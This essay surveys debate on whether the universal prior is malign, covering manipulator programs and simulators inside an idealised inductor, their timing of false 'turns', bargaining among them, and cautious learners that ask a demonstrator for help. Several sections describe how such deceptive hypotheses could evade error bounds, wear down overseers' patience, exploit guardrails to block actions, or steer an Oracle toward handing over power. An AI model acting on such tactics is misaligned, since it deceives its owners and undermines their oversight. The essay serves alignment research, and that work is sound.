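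Christiano is right that the order matters. The record would eliminate a manipulator after it turns, but that doesn't protect the owners if the turn itself ends the record. Rivals can help the owners, but only by accident. If a rival turns early on something minor, its weight passes to the intended program as well as to the other manipulators, and in the example the intended program's share rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

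#### The 2025 exchange on error bounds

Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed in much the same way about a computable version of the prior. The first proposed giving equal weight to all programs up to a certain length that run within a certain time. The resulting inductor would make at most K bits' worth more mistakes than any efficient predictor whose shortest description is K bits long. The commenter cited this bound as a reason to think the inductor would generalize well and not act on goals of its own.

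The second commenter objected that manipulators can also predict very well on average, so they "exist well below the bound". They can choose when to make their false predictions, or make them only about options that nobody is likely to choose. The commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds could rule such programs out. The first commenter replied that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data, not just the average. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. A limit of 1,000 bits still allows the one turn that matters, which adds less than 10 bits of error in the three-manipulator example, and a turn that nobody checks adds none.

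The first commenter also conceded that the bound assumes programs can only output predictions. On real hardware, a program might try to interfere with the machine that runs it.

### Simulations that start again

So far, each manipulator could turn only once. Wei Dai suggests a way around this limit, using an example with a trillion simulations of the inductor's world. Some time after intervening in a simulation, the simulators can stop it and use the computing power for a new one. The new simulation starts from the undisturbed history, which includes everything the inductor has observed up to then. Dai concludes that however long the inductor goes without seeing a departure from ordinary physics, the simulations' combined weight does not fall relative to the real world's, so departures in many directions would always remain probable.

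Wyeth replies that a full description of such a simulation must also specify the moment of intervention. The simulators would choose pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. Because the number of short descriptions is limited, pivotal moments must become rare, and the inductor should eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth doesn't consider this conclusive, because the descriptions of successive moments get longer very slowly. The possibility of such a simulation could influence the inductor for many years, particularly around important decisions.

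Some invented numbers show how slowly this can happen. Suppose the simulators start with 99.9% of the weight and the intended program with 0.1%. Programs in which the simulators intervene at decision t have 1/(t(t + 1)) of the simulators' weight, which is half for the first decision and a sixth for the second. The inductor has seen no intervention before each of the decisions below.

| Decision | Simulators' remaining share | Chance of an intervention now |
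|---|---|---|
| 1st | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10th | 99% | 9% |
| 100th | 91% | 0.9% |
| 1,000th | 50% | 0.05% |

The simulators still have half the weight after nearly a thousand decisions without an intervention, but most of that weight belongs to programs that intervene much later. If they instead divided their weight evenly over exactly a thousand decisions, the chance of an intervention would rise from 0.1% at the first decision to 50% at the last.

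Under either schedule, starting again saves computing power but creates no new weight. Programs that lead to an intervention at the thousandth decision already had their weight before the first, and they kept it by predicting correctly. If a fixed share of the total weight is lost each time, the total shrinks. Dai's conclusion fits better with a naturalized inductor like the one Taylor considers, which might always be outnumbered if the simulators kept a trillion copies running.

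Disagreement among the simulators does not slow the learning, because an undisturbed observation counts against every departure due at that moment, whatever its direction.

### Making rivals fail

A manipulator could also gain weight by making the data hard for its rivals to predict. A program's weight rises relative to a rival's only when it gives a higher probability to what actually happens. Suppose two manipulators have equal weights, and one can influence ten events so that it forecasts each at 90% while the other can do no better than 50%. If all ten events happen, the first ends up with about 357 times the weight of the second.

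A manipulator that wants weight in the universal prior would do best in a world that only it can predict. It would gain nothing from the more predictable universe that Xu thought some civilizations might prefer, because that universe would help its rivals just as much.

To produce such events, a program needs some way to affect the world. People might read a log of the leading programs' reasoning, which a program could use to provoke unusual behaviour. If the inductor reports just the combined forecast, a program can affect the owners only by shifting that forecast. A manipulator with 1% of the weight will rarely change what the owners do, so this kind of sabotage mostly favours a program that is already ahead.

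Rivals that simulate the owners' world might also anticipate the owners' reaction. To do so, they would have to work out the forecast the owners will see, which no program can calculate exactly. The intended program has the same difficulty, so it may predict badly in a world that reacts to the forecasts. The loss bound is therefore less reassuring here, because it only limits how much worse the inductor can do than the intended program.

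### Whether disagreement gives manipulators away

Rivals that want different things must make different false predictions, and an inductor could treat the disagreement as a warning. Cohen and colleagues designed a learner that does roughly this. It imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and keeps a set of leading models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all the models that rank at or above it. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator what to do.

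For example, if one leading model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.2, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.7. If the models assign probability 1 to different actions, it always asks.

Under this rule, the true model can block an action by itself, which it could not do in an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.001, as in the three-manipulator example, and the designers set α to 0.00001. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model then has at least a 99% chance of staying in the leading set forever. While it is there, the learner cannot choose an action to which the true model gives no probability, even if all three manipulators recommend it. The learner instead asks the demonstrator, whose answer eliminates the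 manipulators.

In a small test with about half a million models, the learner imitated a travel agent choosing restaurants for fussy clients. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and over 20 runs no client quit because of the imitation. None of the models was deceptive, so the test shows that the learner can become independent in a simple case, but not how it would cope with manipulators.

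Rivals could make the learner ask for help far more often by turning at different times. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which many models of similar weight agree with the truth except that each errs at a different step. The learner then excludes them one by one, and the true model gains weight very slowly. If half of the remaining wrong models err at each step instead, the true model's weight nearly doubles each time. With a million equally weighted manipulators, the learner would ask for help about a million times in the first case and about twenty times in the second.

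Spreading out their turns would therefore help manipulators as a group, since people might eventually get tired of answering and lower the learner's caution. But a manipulator whose turn triggers a request loses its weight, so it doesn't benefit. Each would prefer the others to use up the demonstrator's patience, which is a weaker form of the incentive to wait. Rivals may also target the same few valuable decisions, where one answer would remove many of them at once.

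Choosing α is harder because it has to be well below the true model's starting weight, and Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on estimating that weight. Their guarantees also require the true model to be among those considered, and their limit on requests for help grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy warned that a system that pauses at every small conflict would pause constantly, while one that allows some margin may let overwhelmingly probable malign hypotheses win. Christiano thought such thresholds stop working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the good hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them.

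Caution can also let manipulators block actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes estimating an action's risk by searching for hypotheses that are both plausible and cautious, and rejecting the action if the estimated risk is too high. A manipulator that counted as plausible could block an action by predicting harm from it. The imitation learner would ask about the conflict and so remove the manipulator, but if a guardrail rejects the action, the prediction may never be tested. The manipulator could then block the same action again.

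If the designers set α too high, the true model may drop out of the leading set, leaving only manipulators. Their rivalry would then be the only safeguard. It would work if any two of them wanted different results, or if even one had no interest in the decision and predicted honestly to keep its weight. The learner would act on a false prediction instead of asking only if every leading manipulator made the same one, which could happen if they shared an interest or had found a way to agree.

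## Bargains among manipulators

Christiano expected rival manipulators to cooperate. In the 2018 exchange about "measly influence", he said that civilizations would probably agree to use their influence to serve compromise values, though he acknowledged that this was a minority view. In 2021 he predicted that if manipulators had a large advantage over harmless programs, they would mostly be competing with one another. He thought it reasonably likely that they would bargain early in their history to avoid waste, and would then use just enough resources to hold most of the inductor's probability between them.

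Rivals could make the second bargain without the first, by limiting the resources they use while still pushing in opposite directions. Either bargain is difficult for civilizations in different universes because they cannot exchange messages, check each other's behaviour or punish a broken promise.

### Cooperation without contact

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes how such parties might cooperate anyway. It starts from a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Each person who answers C gives $2 to each of the other 19, while each person who answers D gets $5. If everyone answers C, each gets $38, and if everyone answers D, each gets $5. But whatever the others do, each person gets $5 more by answering D than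 by answering C.

Oesterheld argues that C is still the better answer if the letter adds that the participants think alike about problems of this kind. Someone who answers C should then expect more of the others to answer C too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. The similarity does not have to be perfect, because with these payoffs C is better if choosing it raises the probability of each other person choosing C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

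Oesterheld applies the argument to civilizations too far apart to affect one another. One implication, according to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), is that people who promote their own values gain evidence that others elsewhere are promoting different ones, so their efforts may neutralize each other. Manipulators with opposed aims are in much the same position. To do better, each would have to work out roughly who the others are and what they want, settle on the same division of the gains, and expect the others to comply.

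### Settling on the same division

Oesterheld and Treutlein both conclude that parties can get the full gains from cooperation only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's values. This leaves open which weights to use. One option is to rescale everyone's values to a common range and add them up, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some parties worse off than without an agreement.

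Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. He thinks it could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

Suppose two manipulators compete for a prize worth 100. Without a bargain, the stronger wins 75 and spends 30, leaving it with 45, and the weaker wins 25 and spends 10, leaving it with 15. A bargain would save nearly all of the 40 they spend. The Nash solution splits that saving equally, so the stronger gets about 65 and the weaker about 35. Dividing the prize in proportion to their weights would give them 75 and 25, and dividing it equally would give them 50 each. Both gain under all three divisions, but if the stronger expects 75 and the weaker expects 50, they have no agreement.

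Superrational reasoning does not single out one of these divisions. Treutlein models it with dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, each party's action is the best one available to it, given what that action implies about everyone else's. Treutlein proves that any outcome that leaves somebody better off than acting alone, and nobody worse off, can be a dependency equilibrium, so all three divisions above would qualify.

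The Nash solution also depends on what would happen without an agreement, and Treutlein says it is unclear what that means for parties who never negotiate. If the two manipulators above expected their efforts to cancel out and leave each with nothing, the Nash solution would give them 50 each.

The gains also shrink as parties become less confident that the others are numerous. Treutlein considers two types of civilization that can each spend resources on either type's values, with diminishing returns. In a simplified version where value grows with the square root of the resources spent, a bargain is worth 41% more than acting alone if each type thinks that half of the other civilizations are of the opposite type. The gain is 5% if each puts that share at a quarter, and 0.6% at a tenth. It falls quickly because each type both receives help less often and gives less of it. The fall is slower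 when returns diminish faster.

### Xu's lottery

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests a simpler arrangement that requires no shared values. Suppose 100 universes have different preferences and equal influence over a decision. If each acts with a 1% chance, Xu says, every universe would get a hundredth of the resources on average.

If each of the 100 universes independently acts with probability 1%, nobody acts 37% of the time, exactly one universe acts 37% of the time, and two or more act 26% of the time. Any other probability would make it less likely that exactly one acts. Any given universe acts alone only 0.37% of the time, compared with 1% if the universes divided the inductors evenly. To reach 1%, the universes need a shared random choice that picks exactly one of them for each inductor.

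The civilizations could use mathematics to run a lottery. For example, each could turn the inductor's data into a number by a fixed rule, look up two digits of pi at that position, and treat them as the number of the winning universe. But they would all have to use the same rule and list the hundred universes in the same order, so they would still face much of the problem of agreeing on a division.

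A civilization's draw has to come out the same way in every version of its history, as a digit of pi does. In universes with chance events, a physical coin toss would not work even for independent draws, because the universal prior contains programs for every way those events could turn out. If a civilization acts only when a physical draw with a 1% chance succeeds, the programs that print the inductor's data will have about 1% of the weight of all the programs that contain it. All 100 civilizations would then reach the same inductor at once, each with 1% of its former weight, and their pushes would offset one another as before.

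#### Who would want to enter

The lottery's appeal depends on what the universes would get without it. Suppose the inductor's owners are choosing a program to run, and each of the 100 universes wants a different one. If all the universes try to influence the choice at once, the owners get no clear answer and choose for themselves, which gives the universes nothing. A 1% chance of having its program chosen is then an improvement for each universe, if the resources at stake are large enough to justify the attempt.

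The result changes if the universes dislike each other's programs. A universe that values its own program at 100, the owners' choice at 0 and a rival's program at −100 would value the lottery at −98, so it would prefer that everyone's efforts cancelled out. On a yes-or-no question with evenly opposed rivals, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the only average gain from the lottery is the resources it saves.

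Whether a universe would rather divide the resources or hold a lottery for all of them depends on its attitude to risk. If it values every unit of resources equally, a guaranteed 1% of them is worth the same to it as a 1% chance of everything. If value grows with the square root of resources, the guaranteed 1% is worth a tenth as much as everything, or ten times as much as the lottery. A universe that can use the resources only in large amounts would prefer the lottery.

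This matters less if the universes hold separate lotteries for many inductors. A universe that enters a million of them will win about 10,000, usually to within 2%, so even a very cautious civilization might accept those odds.

### Parties who break or ignore the bargain

Xu says that the universes would not defect against each other, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is used. Evidential decision theory has similar implications, since an agent following it treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. Under standard causal decision theory, an agent has no reason to comply, because breaking the agreement would not cause anyone else to break it.

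The temptation to cheat is much greater in the lottery than in Hofstadter's game. Suppose one universe acts on every inductor while the other 99 keep to a shared draw, and that when two universes act, each has an even chance of winning. The cheat would win 50.5% of the time instead of 1%. Suppose also that nobody would gain anything if all 100 cheated. If a universe is sure the others will either copy its choice or comply regardless, it should comply only if it thinks the chance of their copying it is above 98%.

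A few parties who never comply can also ruin the lottery for everyone else. If ten of the 100 universes always act, the winner of a draw among the other 90 has only one-eleventh, or about 9%, of the manipulators' weight. If the 90 all act in support of a compromise, they have 90% of the weight. A bargain in which the parties pool their weight therefore survives cheating much better than one in which they take turns.

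The intended program and civilizations that predict honestly cause the same difficulty. Suppose these honest predictors together have ten times the weight of a single manipulator. A hundred manipulators acting together would hold 91% of the probability, but one chosen by lottery to act alone would hold 9%. Christiano's version of the bargain avoids this problem because the number of parties that act depends on the weight needed to outweigh everyone else.

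The incentive to turn last also makes pooling difficult. In the earlier example with three equal manipulators, if one held back while the others turned, its share would rise from 33.3% to 99.7%. The parties would have to expect each other to comply when breaking the agreement benefited them most, unless the decision was so important that no later one mattered.

#### Smaller coalitions

Some parties may also do better by agreeing only with each other. Suppose three universes have equal weight and any two can control a decision. An equal division gives each a third, but two could exclude the other and take half each. The excluded universe would then gain by offering one of the pair two-thirds and keeping the rest. Whatever the division, some pair can improve on it.

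Treutlein proves that a stable division always exists if each party's contributions to the others' values simply add up, and if outsiders respond to a breakaway group in the way worst for it. Influence over a single inductor does not add up this way, because one party's extra weight reduces everyone else's share, so his proof does not rule out the three-universe problem. Parties without contact could not make the series of offers, so each would have to guess which coalition the others had in mind.

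### Whether rivals can model one another

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that nobody in a computable universe can simulate exact use of the universal prior, and saw another difficulty in studying a computable substitute. If the substitute works by running programs, one of those programs may contain the simulators themselves. Their simulation then contains a slower copy of them, so they can never run it far enough ahead to see what they are about to do.

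Suppose two manipulators, A and B, try to simulate each other, each running its simulation at a thousandth of normal speed. After a billion steps, A has simulated only B's first million steps, in which B has simulated only A's first thousand. Neither can find out by simulation what the other will decide at the same moment.

In reply to Nostalgebraist, one commenter pointed out that chess programs face a similar regress, since each player has to think about the other's thinking. A program can still play well if it uses cruder models for moves further ahead, even treating the deepest ones as random. Another commenter compared the problem to a geometry puzzle in which each person knows different measurements of a pyramid. A skilled solver can work out who has enough information to find the volume without simulating anyone's mind, as long as nobody makes mistakes.

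Nostalgebraist doubted that rough models were good enough, because each level of the regress contains a cruder approximation than the one above, and small errors could completely change the result. Another commenter thought a civilization that could see predictions of its own behaviour might end up sending random noise. If it always did the opposite of what it saw, only a random prediction would be consistent with its behaviour. The first commenter answered that other cases leave a few consistent outcomes. If only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the reasoning has supplied 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action.

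Bargaining is closer to this last case, because the parties want to match each other's expectations, whereas the random result comes from a civilization that defies them. The regress is therefore a weaker objection to bargains than it first seems. With rough models of each other, the parties should be able to recognize that cooperation would help, but they may not choose the same terms. For example, if two equal manipulators agree to divide a prize in proportion to their weights, and each mistakenly thinks its own program is one bit shorter, each will claim two-thirds.

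Nostalgebraist also argued that the manipulators might choose a different bargain, in which they all leave the universal prior alone. If they rely on the prior themselves, each would be better off if nobody manipulated it, and superrational reasoning would lead them all to refrain. Nostalgebraist's opponent in the debate agreed that this was possible, but suggested there might be large regions of reality whose inhabitants are powerful and naive. Manipulators who had nothing to fear from those inhabitants would have no reason to avoid manipulating them.

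### Factions within one universe

Factions that share a universe can talk, write contracts and enforce them, at least while they are in contact. They also have more to bargain over, because they may need the same output channel.

Cohen doubted that a few enthusiasts would get the control they needed, because he thought influencing the output would mean rearranging things everyone cares about. If one inhabitant in a thousand wanted to try, the other 999 would probably not allow it. Christiano thought that a civilization would need to control only a few simple regions, which might even acquire a kind of spiritual significance. In that case, the enthusiasts might be able to buy the region they needed, since it would be worth little to anyone else.

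The commenter who predicted an intergalactic war over the output string also doubted that the inhabitants would care enough to try to influence it, because nobody would look at it until they were all dead. Xu, who thought such a war unlikely, replied that people with goals care about what happens to their values after they die.

When factions share a channel, any faction that can corrupt a single bit of the inductor's data can ruin the attempt for everyone. This gives even hostile factions a reason to settle, but it also lets a small faction demand a large share. Treutlein shows that a bargain based on what each party could threaten to do can leave some parties worse off than if they had no agreement.

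Christiano's emphasis on bargaining early makes most sense for factions within one universe. If they reach an agreement while they still live close together, they can enforce it, which may become impossible once they have spread across a large universe. An early bargain between universes instead saves resources that the parties would otherwise spend competing.

### Who gains from coordination, and by how much

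The table illustrates the possible savings using the free-entry model. Each manipulator has the same weight as all the harmless programs together, and full control is worth 1,000 times the resources an attempt takes. The last two columns give each manipulator's average gain after subtracting the resources used, measured in the resources one attempt takes. In the compromise, 31 manipulators act on behalf of all, the number that produces the largest total gain.

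| Arrangement | Manipulators' combined share | Gain each, 100 manipulators | Gain each, 999 manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All act for themselves | 99% or more | 8.9 | 0 |
| Each acts with a 1 in 100 or 1 in 999 chance | 37% on average | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| A shared draw picks one | 50% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 31 act for a compromise | 97% | 9.4 | 0.94 |

How much manipulators can save by coordinating depends heavily on how many of them there are. With 100 manipulators, the compromise is only about 5% better than acting separately, and both versions of the lottery are worse than no agreement. With 999, competition would use up the entire prize, so even the lottery helps.

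Rivals with different priorities can gain much more by trading influence than by competing for it. Suppose two equally strong manipulators target the same two inductors. One values control of the first at 10 and of the second at 1, and the other has the opposite priorities. If they compete for both, each gets half the influence over each inductor, for a total value of 5.5 per manipulator. If each leaves the other's preferred inductor alone, each gets 10, an improvement of 82%. If they valued both inductors equally, the trade would gain them nothing.

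A dominant manipulator has little reason to bargain. If its program is 10 bits shorter than its only rival's, it already has 99.9% of their combined weight, so an agreement could increase its influence by at most 0.1%. The rival would gain a lot from an equal division but has almost nothing to offer in return. It might still receive something. Oesterheld argues that a superrational agent should help others that cannot help it, because similar reasoning may lead stronger agents elsewhere to help it in turn.

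The inductor's owners usually lose when manipulators pool their influence, because the manipulators' efforts no longer offset one another. The owners might still get a share if the agreement included their values. Xu mentions Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct the goals of a system that would control the entire future. Manipulators would have strong reason to interfere, but if civilizations do trade with one another, Xu thinks the resulting goals might include some fraction of human values, though he does not estimate how large.

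## Whether competition makes the posterior malign or only foreign

An inductor's posterior is the weight it gives each program after conditioning on its data. Foreign programs could hold nearly all of that weight whether their inhabitants form a coalition, oppose one another or predict honestly. Competition among the inhabitants might make the inductor's forecasts more or less accurate, and the argument for each view depends on several separate premises.

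### Premises under which competition helps

Malign influence would fade if civilizations that always predict honestly outlasted those that manipulate. Suppose the honest civilizations start with 1% of the foreign weight, and at each important decision half of the remaining manipulators give false predictions and lose their weight when the outcome proves them wrong. After ten decisions, the honest civilizations have 91% of the foreign weight. But this doesn't protect the first decision, when manipulators with nearly half of the foreign weight give false predictions. It also fails if nobody observes the outcomes, because the manipulators then keep their weight.

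Straight players would have to be common from the start to protect the early decisions. Cohen estimates that only one in 32 of the civilizations that control their world's output would do so to manipulate anyone, which would make straight players common enough. If the other 31 predict accurately and all 32 have equal weight, manipulators can move a forecast by at most about three percentage points. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thought some foreign influence would even be useful. For example, someone who used the prior to compress photographs would benefit if worlds with intelligent life made wheels and rectangular buildings more probable.

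Competition also helps if the manipulators want to push forecasts in different directions, although their opposing efforts still move confident forecasts towards 50%. That assumption is least plausible for questions about handing over power, because nearly all of them would want the same answer.

A compromise among manipulators might also include the values of the inductor's owners. Xu thought this might happen through trade if people tried Christiano's "hail mary" of letting the universal prior set the goals of a system that controls the future. A commenter objected that nothing in the procedure favours civilizations that trade over those that don't, and Xu agreed that trade was a separate consideration. The owners' share would depend on what they could offer. If a bargain divided influence by weight and the intended program had 0.1% of the weight, the owners would get a thousandth of the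 future. They might be satisfied with that, but the manipulators would still have distorted predictions to arrange it.

Another commenter saw the manipulators' values as useful information, arguing that if there are right answers about what to value, people should want to know what agents in many universes care about, and could learn it from the prior without extra effort. Xu conceded that this might be an advantage for someone who believes in such answers. But the posterior would be a poor survey of values, because it weights civilizations by the simplicity of their universes and their willingness to interfere.

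### Premises under which competition hurts

Xu describes his argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", because it requires only one simple universe with interested inhabitants.

But whatever makes one willing civilization likely also tends to make several likely. Suppose 20 universes are equally simple and each has a 10% chance of containing a willing civilization. The chance of at least one is then 88%, made up of a 27% chance of exactly one and a 61% chance of two or more. One willing civilization is enough for foreign influence, but to have a large net effect it must also have much more influence than its opponents, or care about a decision that few of them care about.

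Repeated decisions favour the manipulators, because a manipulator may need to succeed only once, while the owners need the rivals to offset one another on every decision that could ruin the owners. If manipulators had an independent 1% chance of capturing each of 100 such decisions, the chance that they captured at least one would be 63%.

Competition may also leave the inductor with more skilful opponents. Suppose the intended program and each of 1,000 manipulators start with equal weight. Ten of the manipulators predict as well as the intended program, and the other 990 lose an average of 0.1 bits more per observation. After 100 observations, the weight of each weaker manipulator has typically fallen by a factor of about 1,000 relative to the intended program. The manipulators' combined share has fallen from 99.9% to about 92%, but ten of them now hold nearly all of it. If each manipulator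 pushes in a random direction on a question where the intended program forecasts 50%, the typical net push rises from about 0.016 to about 0.13.

The data would weed out poor imitators even if each manipulator had no rivals. A larger field only makes it more likely that some imitators are very good. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a civilization in the future of the inductor's own universe could reuse the records of what the inductor saw, so the best imitators might live there. But that universe would be no simpler than the one in the intended program, so the civilization would gain an advantage only from a simpler output channel.

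A coalition makes the distortion worse without adding any weight. If a hundred equal manipulators with random aims all agree to support one compromise, their typical net push can rise from 10% of the gross push to 100%.

### What Adversaria would have to do

These premises matter only if manipulators have substantial weight. Wyeth became less sceptical that they could use that weight for an attack after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, the theory of idealized agents.

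He changed his mind because the prior does not favour data that a predictor would be likely to see. The bits might as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, so the intended program needs extra length to specify a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The simulators in his Adversaria care only about decision-makers, so their program needs little extra length to specify this. People already know that anyone reasoning about the universe is a physical part of it, and would not think this fact needs explaining.

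Wyeth also gives a reason to think the saving is limited. If Adversaria is full of intelligent life, its laws provide a short way to define intelligence. A harmless program could include those laws to define intelligence, then search for intelligent observers in Predictoria, the inductor's universe. Specifying the inductor's sensor should therefore take not many more bits than specifying Adversaria's laws. More rivals would not obviously change this, because each new Adversaria would give harmless programs another way to define intelligence.

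Wyeth's list of what the argument demands of Adversaria has six items:

- Its laws must have a short description.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. A program that needed an explicit definition of intelligence could use it to find the predictor in Predictoria directly.
- That life must probably appear fairly early.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes.
- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
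- They may have to coordinate with similar civilizations, even though they may find it difficult to reason about one another.

Predictoria must also be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need to run far more simulations to include it. Its predictors must be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately. Wyeth concludes that even if all these conditions hold, Adversaria would not be drastically more probable than the alternatives and would lose weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

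The first five demands reduce the number of manipulators, which can help or harm the inductor. Suppose the demands eliminate nine-tenths of a group of equal manipulators with random aims. If harmless programs hold most of the weight, the typical net push falls by a factor of about three. If manipulators hold nearly all the weight, the survivors gain what the others lost and face fewer opponents, so the typical net push rises by a factor of about three.

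Coordination may not be necessary. Wyeth notes that if there is only one universe like Adversaria, the inductor will in principle predict its values. If there are several, any leaning they share could replace an agreement.

### Whether an inductor can infer its simulators' goals

Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for God. In that argument, it seems unlikely that you would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator made you one, and you should work out what the creator wants. Competing simulators are like rival gods with incompatible commandments. An inductor can satisfy one only if it can tell which commandment carries more weight.

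One commenter objected to Wyeth that a multiverse contains simulators with every possible goal, and thought the inductor could learn nothing about this. A commenter on Matolcsi's post made a similar objection and added that more computing power helps with almost any goal, so a civilization's ability to run simulations is equally good evidence for almost every set of values.

If that is right, the inductor should not change its beliefs about the values of advanced civilizations when it learns that it is in a simulation. But it need not have started out believing that those values were evenly divided. If 70% of the relevant civilizations, by weight, want one outcome and 30% want another, and both groups run simulations equally often, the inductor should still expect the first outcome to have 70% support. The objection shows that being simulated adds no information about these values, but the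 inductor may already have some.

The rest would have to come from Kosoy's metacosmology, an estimate of which civilizations arise in simple universes and what they want. In her review of Xu's post, she argues that the danger requires a preference for simple explanations, enough reasoning power to do metacosmology, and hypotheses that refer directly to the reasoner's own observations. It does not depend on the other details of Solomonoff induction. She calls a reasoner with such hypotheses cartesian. Its hypotheses need bridge rules, which connect the physical world to what the reasoner sees, and simulators can gain an advantage by making those rules short.

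A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in such an argument. Kosoy answered that this was only because nobody yet knows metacosmology, and asked the commenter to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact values of physical constants when nothing else did. No one has produced such an explanation.

Matolcsi's version of the argument does not use the universal prior. The simulators can live in universes like ours and outweigh reality by running many simulations that each take little compute. In the original version, one simulation might be enough if it occupied a place with a very short description in a very simple universe. Matolcsi's Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about what is out there, so it does not have to compute the prior.

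He also rejected a commenter's view that every demand is as likely as its opposite, arguing that the simulators share an interest in a handover of power. He expected superintelligent systems to learn at least something about the distribution of simulators' values, and thought this would be enough.

### Steering an inductor when demands conflict

The commenter who defended agnosticism suggested a version of Matolcsi's war story in which humanity won and its descendants are now simulating the Oracle to counter the aliens' influence. The commenter thought this was no less likely than simulation by the aliens.

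An example with invented numbers shows how much information the Oracle would need about the two sides. Suppose the intended program gives an 80% chance that the president will approve if humanity fights and a 30% chance if it gives in. Each simulator shows the president approving if humanity does what the simulator wants, and disapproving otherwise. Humanity chooses the option with the higher forecast chance of approval.

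| Simulators' share of the Oracle's probability | Share of simulators that must favour giving in to reverse the choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 75% |
| 90% | more than 52.8% |
| 99% | more than 50.3% |
| 99.9% | more than 50.03% |

A little information is therefore enough if simulators dominate the posterior, as Matolcsi supposed, but not if they hold only half of it. If the simulators are evenly divided, the forecast for fighting always stays above the forecast for giving in. Even with 99% of the probability, they lower the first only to 50.3% and raise the second only to 49.8%. Exact balance gives more protection to people who compare options than to people who act on a threshold, like the engineers in the rocket example.

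This protection is fragile. If the Oracle overestimates the aliens' support among simulators by one percentage point, the gap between the forecasts moves by about two points, which is four times the remaining difference. Humanity would then give in because of an error in metacosmology, even though the simulators' demands were balanced.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a better decision theory would solve the problem. If an agent refused to do what simulators wanted whenever they were simulating it to influence its actions, they would have no reason to try. Another commenter replied that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that model comes from the prior. From the agent's point of view, a malign hypothesis is just a belief about the world. For example, the agent might suddenly expect most of its available actions to end in disaster.

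A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that agents who took unsupported threats seriously would not survive, because anyone could keep making new threats, and that training would remove such behaviour long before systems became superintelligent. Matolcsi agreed that training would not produce his Oracle and called his argument mostly a thought experiment. An ideal inductor has no such training and only forecasts, so any refusal to give in to threats would have to come from its owners.

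### Whether the foreign programs are simply right

If foreign programs dominate the posterior, the inductor may be in one of their simulations. One commenter on Xu's post took the argument to show that "reality itself is malign", and wanted agents that could cope with this rather than agents with a different prior. Veedrac similarly wrote that if the simplest program containing your predictions is an attempt to manipulate you, you probably are being manipulated. On this view, an inductor with many rival simulators should expect interventions in many directions, and a forecast that averages over them is correct.

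Another reader of Xu's post suggested looking at where the foreign programs get their advantage. If it exists only because the intended program needs many bits to locate the data in its universe, it seems to be a fault in the prior. If our universe is so valuable to simulators that their existence is hardly a coincidence, the argument just gives us a reason to think we live in a simulation. Kosoy's imagined explanation of the physical constants would be evidence that we live in a simulation, while the saving that changed Wyeth's mind is closer to a fault in the prior.

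A commenter on Wyeth's post compared the danger of a faulty prior to a bad trade. If the prior weights universes correctly, a manipulator that dominates the posterior is offering the inductor a fair deal. If the prior gives far too much weight to universes that are only a few bits simpler, the manipulator can persuade the inductor to trade its whole universe for a small share of another. Wyeth replied that experience should correct a mistaken belief about which universe the inductor is in. The commenter answered that it can't while the simulation and the real world look the same. This is right, because programs that have made identical predictions keep the relative weights the prior gave them. Wyeth also thought people could avoid the problem by choosing a prior that doesn't overweight simulations, but an inductor already using a faulty prior can't do this.

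Competition makes a faulty prior more dangerous. Suppose the prior's errors about different simulators' universes are random, with a standard deviation of 10 bits. Among ten such universes, the largest overestimate averages about 15 bits. Among a thousand, it averages about 32 bits, a factor of roughly five billion. If the universes are otherwise equally probable, the most overestimated one gets the most weight. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. When there are many potential simulators, one simulator's lead in the posterior is therefore weak evidence that the inductor is in its simulation.

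This kind of error is possible only if some prior is correct. Matolcsi thought there might be an objective measure of how real different universes are. A commenter on his post thought choosing a prior was more like choosing ethical values, though mathematical facts might make some choices more natural. If the commenter is right, a manipulator's lead may reflect only the inductor's choice of reference machine.

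An inductor's belief about where it is may be correct and still mislead its owners. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone interested only in the Oracle would simulate his life in such detail. The Oracle concedes that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Matolcsi insists that the Oracle isn't making an elementary mistake, since most beings like it are in simulations. But a farmer who does exist has good reason to think he is in the real world, or in a simulation of all of it. One commenter therefore proposed designing the Oracle to be accurate only for its makers in the original universe.

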